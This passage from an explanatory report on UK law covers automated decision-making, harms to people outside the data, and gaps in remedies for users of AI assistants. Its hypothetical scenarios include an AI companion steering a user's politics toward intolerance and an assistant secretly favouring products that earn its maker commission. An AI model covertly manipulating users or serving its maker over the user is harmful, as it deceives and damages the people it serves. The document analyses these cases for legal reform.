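Article 22A puts the test of meaningful human involvement in the legislation itself. Article 22B still prohibits significant automated decisions that use special categories of data, such as information about health or ethnicity, unless the person explicitly consents or the decision meets strict conditions linked both to a substantial public interest and to a contract or the law. It also stops organisations from relying on a recognised legitimate interest to make any significant automated decision. A shop therefore can't rely on its interest in preventing crime to let facial recognition software ban customers by itself, if a ban is serious enough to count as significant.

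For other significant decisions, Article 22C requires the controller to give people information about the decision and let them put their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D lets ministers make regulations about what counts as meaningful human involvement or a significant effect, so they could widen or narrow the protection without a new Act. Both Houses of Parliament must approve these regulations.

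Opponents had asked Parliament to keep the old rule. Written evidence published by UK Parliament described human involvement as a safety net, though not a cure for every problem, and noted that the DWP cites it as a key safeguard when using software to look for benefit fraud. If the DWP chatbot in AWO's third scenario only gives advice, neither the old rule nor the new one covers it, because both apply only to decisions.

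The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6) Regulations 2026* (2026) brought the new articles into force on 5 February 2026, one week after a minister signed the regulations. The old safeguards still apply to decisions taken before that date. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* (2026) quotes the ICO describing the new system as "a right of challenge with safeguards".

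Organisations have had to work with these rules without final guidance. The ICO published a draft, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on 31 March and closed its consultation on 29 May. The draft covers how to recognise a solely automated decision, when restrictions apply and which safeguards to provide. Regulations requiring a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions took effect earlier in May, according to Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force* (2026). Rijo's *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (2026) reports that in October the ICO was still collecting evidence about AI agents for that code. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

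By then the ICO had a new name and structure. The government announced in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026) that a board would take over from a single commissioner on 30 September, with the same role and powers. Stephanie Peacock, the minister who welcomed the change, had questioned Lawrence-Archer about the DPDI Bill in 2023, when she was an opposition MP.

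### Remedies adopted by late 2026

Most of the proposals that would have added to people's rights had not become law. The Act gave representative bodies no new power to bring claims or super-complaints. There was no AI ombudsman and no single statement of people's rights. The planned code will explain the law on AI and personal data in one place, but it is for the organisations that use the data and won't cover the Equality Act. The government had also not published the review of existing protections that the institute wanted.

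The Act did create one new duty that should help people with ordinary complaints. Since 19 June 2026, controllers have had to handle data protection complaints under a statutory process. But anyone unhappy with the answer still depends on the regulator, the ICO. In June 2026, Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reported that critics called the ICO's new system for sorting complaints a "digital bin" and were threatening it with legal action for allegedly ignoring thousands of them.

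## Later cases: people outside the data and users of AI assistants

Only someone whose data an organisation has used can complain under the UK GDPR. Software can also harm people it holds no data about, and in October 2023 Lawrence-Archer and Ravi Naik completed an analysis of what UK law offers them. AWO's client was Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI. *Developing a Framework for Collective Data Rights*, by the campaign's founder, Tennison (2024), credits the work to both lawyers, so the analysis is better evidence of Lawrence-Archer's own views than the ratings AWO produced for the Ada Lovelace Institute.

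Two years later, he and his colleague Lucie Audibert turned to users of AI assistants, who, by contrast, may tell a company almost everything about themselves.

### Harmed by data about other people

The UK GDPR gives rights to data subjects, the identifiable people whom personal data is about. Statistics that can no longer identify anyone have no data subject. Tennison gives the example of navigation apps that send drivers down residential streets to avoid traffic jams. Residents get more pollution and more dangerous roads. But because the apps use data about drivers and congestion, the residents have no data of their own that they could ask to see, correct or stop the apps from using.

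A lender that judges an applicant by the record of similar customers also uses her own data, so she keeps her rights. People lose these rights only when an organisation affects them without using any data about them. But organisations have a reason to work that way, because anonymous data brings fewer legal duties and is easier to share or sell.

Some people doubt that this matters, since equality, consumer and employment law might protect the residents instead. Tennison explains in *Does the law allow non data subjects to challenge algorithmic harms?* that Connected by Data commissioned the analysis to find out whether they do. The lawyers worked through three invented cases.

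### More patrols, more searches

In the first case, the Metropolitan Police (the Met) adopts a tool that uses anonymous statistics on past crimes and arrests to predict where offences such as drug possession will happen. The Met sends more patrols to those places, which have far more ethnic minority residents than average, and officers there stop and search people. If past policing was biased, the tool can make the bias worse, because extra patrols lead to extra arrests, which go into the statistics. Police forces in the UK already use AI to anticipate crime hotspots, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *United Kingdom*.

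Suppose officers have searched a young man on his own street four times in six months. He could challenge any of those searches. Officers normally need reasonable grounds to believe that someone is carrying weapons, drugs or stolen property, although a "section 60 order" lets them search without such grounds. But if every search was lawful, his complaint is that so many officers were on his street, and the tool used to send them there used no data about him.

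Equality law gives him some protection. Under the public sector equality duty, the Met must have "due regard" to how the tool affects different groups. The duty continues after launch, so the Met must take account of new evidence about who is being searched. It can't delegate the duty to software, so a lack of human oversight might breach it. However, the duty only governs how the Met reaches its decision. According to Tennison's summary of the lawyers' findings, the Met could consider the effect on ethnic minority residents and still lawfully send more patrols to their areas. The ban on indirect discrimination has a similar weakness, because the Met could argue that it is justified in sending officers where recorded crime is highest.

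He may never find out that the tool exists. The Freedom of Information Act lets the police refuse to explain how they allocate patrols. Public bodies often publish their equality assessments, but they don't have to. He could look up local crime figures on a public website and see some of the data that went into the tool, but not how the tool used it.

If he does find out, he can complain to the Met and then to the police complaints watchdog, which is unlikely to investigate. His main legal route is judicial review, in which a court decides whether a public body acted lawfully. He or a local community group could bring the case, but they would need at least £20,000 to £30,000, even with some protection against costs. They would have to start within three months of the tool's introduction or of a specific decision, and a biased pattern of patrols may take longer than that to show up in the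 figures. If they won, the Met might have to reconsider, but he would get no compensation.

Data rights would not necessarily have helped the man in the scenario. Tennison cites Awate Suleiman, a musician who spent more than 30 months trying to find out whether he was on the Gangs Matrix, a Met database of suspected gang members. The Met told him that he was not on it only after he began legal proceedings. The man in the scenario is worse off because he has no record to ask about, but Suleiman's experience suggests that even if he had one, the police could have resisted his request for a long time.

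### Train fares and missing posts

In the second case, a train company lets an algorithm raise fares when it expects trains to be full. In the third, a social media company's AI tool removes too many legitimate posts, especially LGBTQ+ content and posts in languages other than English. Tennison's summary shows how differently the three groups would fare:

| Question | Police patrols | Train fares | Social media posts |
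|---|---|---|---|
| Could the people affected stop the system? | No | No | No |
| Would anyone inform them that it exists? | Unlikely | Unlikely, but they would probably notice | Yes |
| Do they have a legal right to redress? | No | Yes | Possibly |
| Is it practical to take legal action? | Unlikely | Yes | Possibly |

Rail passengers do best because of competition law, which doesn't depend on the use of their data. A train company often has no real rival on its route, and the law forbids it to abuse that position by charging excessive prices. One passenger can bring a claim in the Competition Appeal Tribunal for everyone affected, without asking each of them first. The total damages can be large enough for outside investors to pay the legal costs. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces competition and consumer law, can also investigate.

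All this helps only if the prices are unlawful. A care worker who pays more because her early train is full has no claim. If higher fares affect one ethnic group more than others, the company can probably justify them as a way of spreading demand. Passengers would also struggle to spot a faulty algorithm, because they don't know what the normal fare should be.

When a social media platform removes a post, the person who posted it can appeal, but the people who would have read it can't and may not know it existed. The Online Safety Act, which was still a bill when Lawrence-Archer and Naik wrote, requires large platforms to publish assessments of their effects on free expression. It also allows approved organisations to make super-complaints to Ofcom, the communications regulator. The two lawyers nevertheless thought the limits on excessive moderation "relatively weak", and expected the law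 as a whole to encourage platforms to remove more content.

The man the police keep searching has arguably suffered the most serious harm of the three, and he has the least chance of redress. Passengers have a good remedy because Parliament designed one for losses that are small for each person but large in total. Parliament could also design remedies for other harms.

### Would rights for groups help?

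Tennison thinks communities should have their own data rights, and suggests three changes that could come first. Organisations would have to assess harm to communities and consult the people affected, not only those whose data they use. Groups could seek redress together. Organisations would also have to publish more about their systems and their effects on society.

Lubin (2023), in *Collective Data Rights and Their Possible Abuse*, urges caution but doesn't reject the idea outright. One of his worries, as Tennison reports it, is that a majority could use a group's rights at the expense of a minority. In the police case, for example, some residents may feel harassed by patrols that their neighbours want. Tennison replies that minorities need such rights most, and that any scheme would have to protect them specifically.

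She also finds a serious problem with the most ambitious version, a right for communities to refuse consent. If this right copied the UK GDPR's exceptions, the organisations in all three cases could avoid it. The police would rely on their public task, the social media company on a legal obligation, and the train company on its legitimate interests. Consultation and group claims look more useful. A group claim with a longer deadline would help the man in the police case more than a vote on the tool, which his neighbours might win.

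### Assistants that know their users well

The Ada Lovelace Institute published *The Regulation of Delegation* on 1 December 2025. Lawrence-Archer and Audibert wrote the legal analysis behind it, which covers the law of England and Wales. It concerns what the institute calls Advanced AI Assistants. These are apps, built on large AI models, that converse fluently, adapt to each user and "adopt particular human-like roles", according to the definition quoted in Wiggin's *Advanced AI Assistants*.

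Smakman, who commissioned the analysis with Harry Farmer, describes its four scenarios. A wellbeing assistant fails to detect that its user's mental health is getting worse. A personal assistant makes purchases and investments that are bad for its user. An assistant linked to a legal centre gives someone on legal aid the wrong advice about a housing or benefits claim. An AI companion talks with its user about many subjects, including politics, and gradually moves them towards more intolerant views.

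### Bad legal advice and a lost home

Suppose the legal assistant helps a tenant reply to an eviction claim. It cites a defence that doesn't exist and leaves out a good one, and she loses her home.

She could sue the developer for negligence, but would have to prove that it fell below the standard of care the law expects. Smakman says this standard is poorly defined for such a new product. All assistants sometimes invent things, so one invented defence doesn't prove that the developer was careless. The Legal Services Board (2026), which oversees the regulators of lawyers in England and Wales, has since reviewed 234 documents from eight jurisdictions. It found almost no standards designed for AI legal tools that the public use directly, so a court would have little to measure the developer against.

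The rules for lawyers may help her more if a solicitor at the legal centre took on her case, because the solicitor would owe her a duty of care whatever software the centre used. If the centre only gave her a link to the assistant, her position is much weaker. Consumer law requires a business to provide a paid service with reasonable care and skill, but she probably didn't pay anyone.

The UK GDPR should let her obtain her own conversation, which would show what the assistant told her but not why. According to Smakman, the right to information covers how a company uses personal data in general, not how an assistant worked in a particular case. An Equality Act claim would face the same problem as the mortgage applicant's, because she would need other people's conversations to show that the assistant served a protected group worse.

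Her trust in the assistant could also weaken her claim, even though assistants encourage users to rely on them. The law may expect people to limit their losses when they can, so the developer could argue that she should have checked the advice with a human.

She may still be better off with such tools than without them. The Legal Services Board says that about 32% of adults in England and Wales with a legal problem get no professional help. For many of them, the alternative to an unreliable assistant is no advice at all, which is a good reason to set standards for these products rather than ban them.

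### Wellbeing, money and politics

The user of the wellbeing assistant has a different problem, because strict rules for medical devices exist but probably don't apply. An app counts as a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, and Smakman says that one sold as "wellbeing or emotional support" is unlikely to qualify. The company can therefore avoid the rules through its marketing, even if people in a crisis use the app as they would a therapist. The user then has to rely on general law, which offers no clear remedy for this kind of emotional harm.

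More law applies to the personal assistant. Financial regulation may cover its investments, and consumer law may cover its purchases. But the legal status of an assistant's "decisions" is unclear. If the user told the assistant to "find me a good deal" and it bought something overpriced, the shop may have done nothing wrong. The user would have to show that the assistant's maker misled them or broke a duty to them, with little information about why the assistant chose that product.

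The political companion is the hardest case for existing law. The UK GDPR treats information about someone's political opinions as especially sensitive, so the company needs a strong legal basis, such as explicit consent, to use it. The user can also ask for a copy of the data or withdraw that consent. But those rules govern how the data is used, and a company could follow them while its product kept pushing the user's politics in one direction. Consumer law targets practices that distort what people buy rather than how they vote, and the Human Rights Act again doesn't directly bind a private company. The user may not feel harmed, because by then they sincerely hold the new views.

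Few people would want the courts to compensate them when a friend or a newspaper changes their politics. Smakman replies that a company can now do this in private conversations with many people at once, after learning what each of them believes. As with the police tool, no single person's loss might justify a claim, although the total effect could be large. A remedy that depends on individual users complaining is badly suited to this kind of harm.

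The institute drew a stronger conclusion than AWO did in public. MLex's *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds* (2025) quotes the institute's study as finding "no meaningful protection" in the law, while Wiggin quotes the milder "insufficient protection" from the same report. AWO wrote of "a range of issues" and "real concerns about gaps in protection". "No meaningful protection" is close to the truth for the political companion, but "insufficient" fits the scenarios better overall, because the personal assistant's user has some real protection, and so does the tenant if a solicitor took her case.

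### Regulators say the law already applies

The CMA, a British regulator, gave a more reassuring account in March 2026. In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, it told businesses that they are responsible if an AI agent they use does something illegal. Chan adds in *When AI Acts* (2026) that this holds even if another company designed the agent, and that fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. The guidance is not legally binding, as RPC notes in *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, but the consumer law behind it is.

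The ICO took the same position on data protection. Later that month, the two regulators joined Ofcom and the FCA in a paper on AI agents, *The Future of Agentic AI*, published by the DRCF, the forum in which the four work together. All four think existing law applies to agents, according to Ashurst's *exploring risk and regulatory remits in the emerging landscape of agentic AI*.

Many businesses agree. Organisations that responded to the DRCF wanted more clarity but no new legislation aimed at agents, according to IAPP's *UK DRCF highlights risk-based approach to agentic AI*. In TSO's *Agentic AI and regulation*, a participant in one of the forum's discussions wrote that "we do not need to reinvent regulation" but to apply it better. Firms also told the DRCF that rules should depend on outcomes, not on whether a product is labelled "agentic".

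Businesses have an obvious interest in avoiding new duties, but that last argument is a good one. It also undermines their case for leaving the law alone. The medical device rules depend on what a company says its product is for, so the law would have to change before rules based on outcomes could cover what the wellbeing assistant actually does to people.

Existing law protects people in some cases but not others. If the personal assistant secretly favoured products that earned its maker a commission, the CMA could treat this as misleading, fine the company and make it compensate customers without their having to sue. This would protect customers, but only if the CMA chose to investigate.

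The regulators' position helps the tenant much less. It stops the developer from blaming the software, but she still has to prove that the developer broke a legal duty, and nobody has settled what that duty requires. In the political companion case, there may be no breach for a regulator to punish. Saying that "the law applies" mostly answers the first of AWO's five questions, about duties before use. The prospect of large fines improves the answer to the second, about prevention, but does little for a user who has to discover the harm, prove it and find an affordable way to claim.

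The ICO itself has warned that complex agents will make it harder for people to understand how companies use their data and to exercise their rights, Chan reports. Several companies may each supply part of one agent, so it can also be hard to tell which of them is the controller. According to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*, at least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI and none specialises in it. A user may therefore not know where to complain.

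### Calls for an AI Bill

In June 2026, the government announced a ban on "romantic companion" chatbots for under-18s, its most specific response to harm from assistants. McStay (2026), in *Intimate Functionality*, argues that the ban does not match how teenagers use AI, since they mostly turn to ChatGPT as a confidant rather than a romantic partner. The ban would not help adults in any of the institute's four scenarios.

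Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights went much further in September. It called the law on AI "patchy and confused" and asked for an AI Bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. It also objected that big developers can pass their legal liability on to the organisations that use their systems. Changing that would matter to the tenant, because a small legal centre is poorly placed to test an AI model or pay for its mistakes.

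An AI law could also help the man in the police case. If its duties depended on what a system does, they could cover the patrol tool even though it used no personal data. But the committee's proposals focus on human rights, so higher train fares would probably remain a matter for competition law.

The government's reply was due by 14 November. In the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), dated 1 December, signatories from ten organisations told the prime minister that it had still not appeared.
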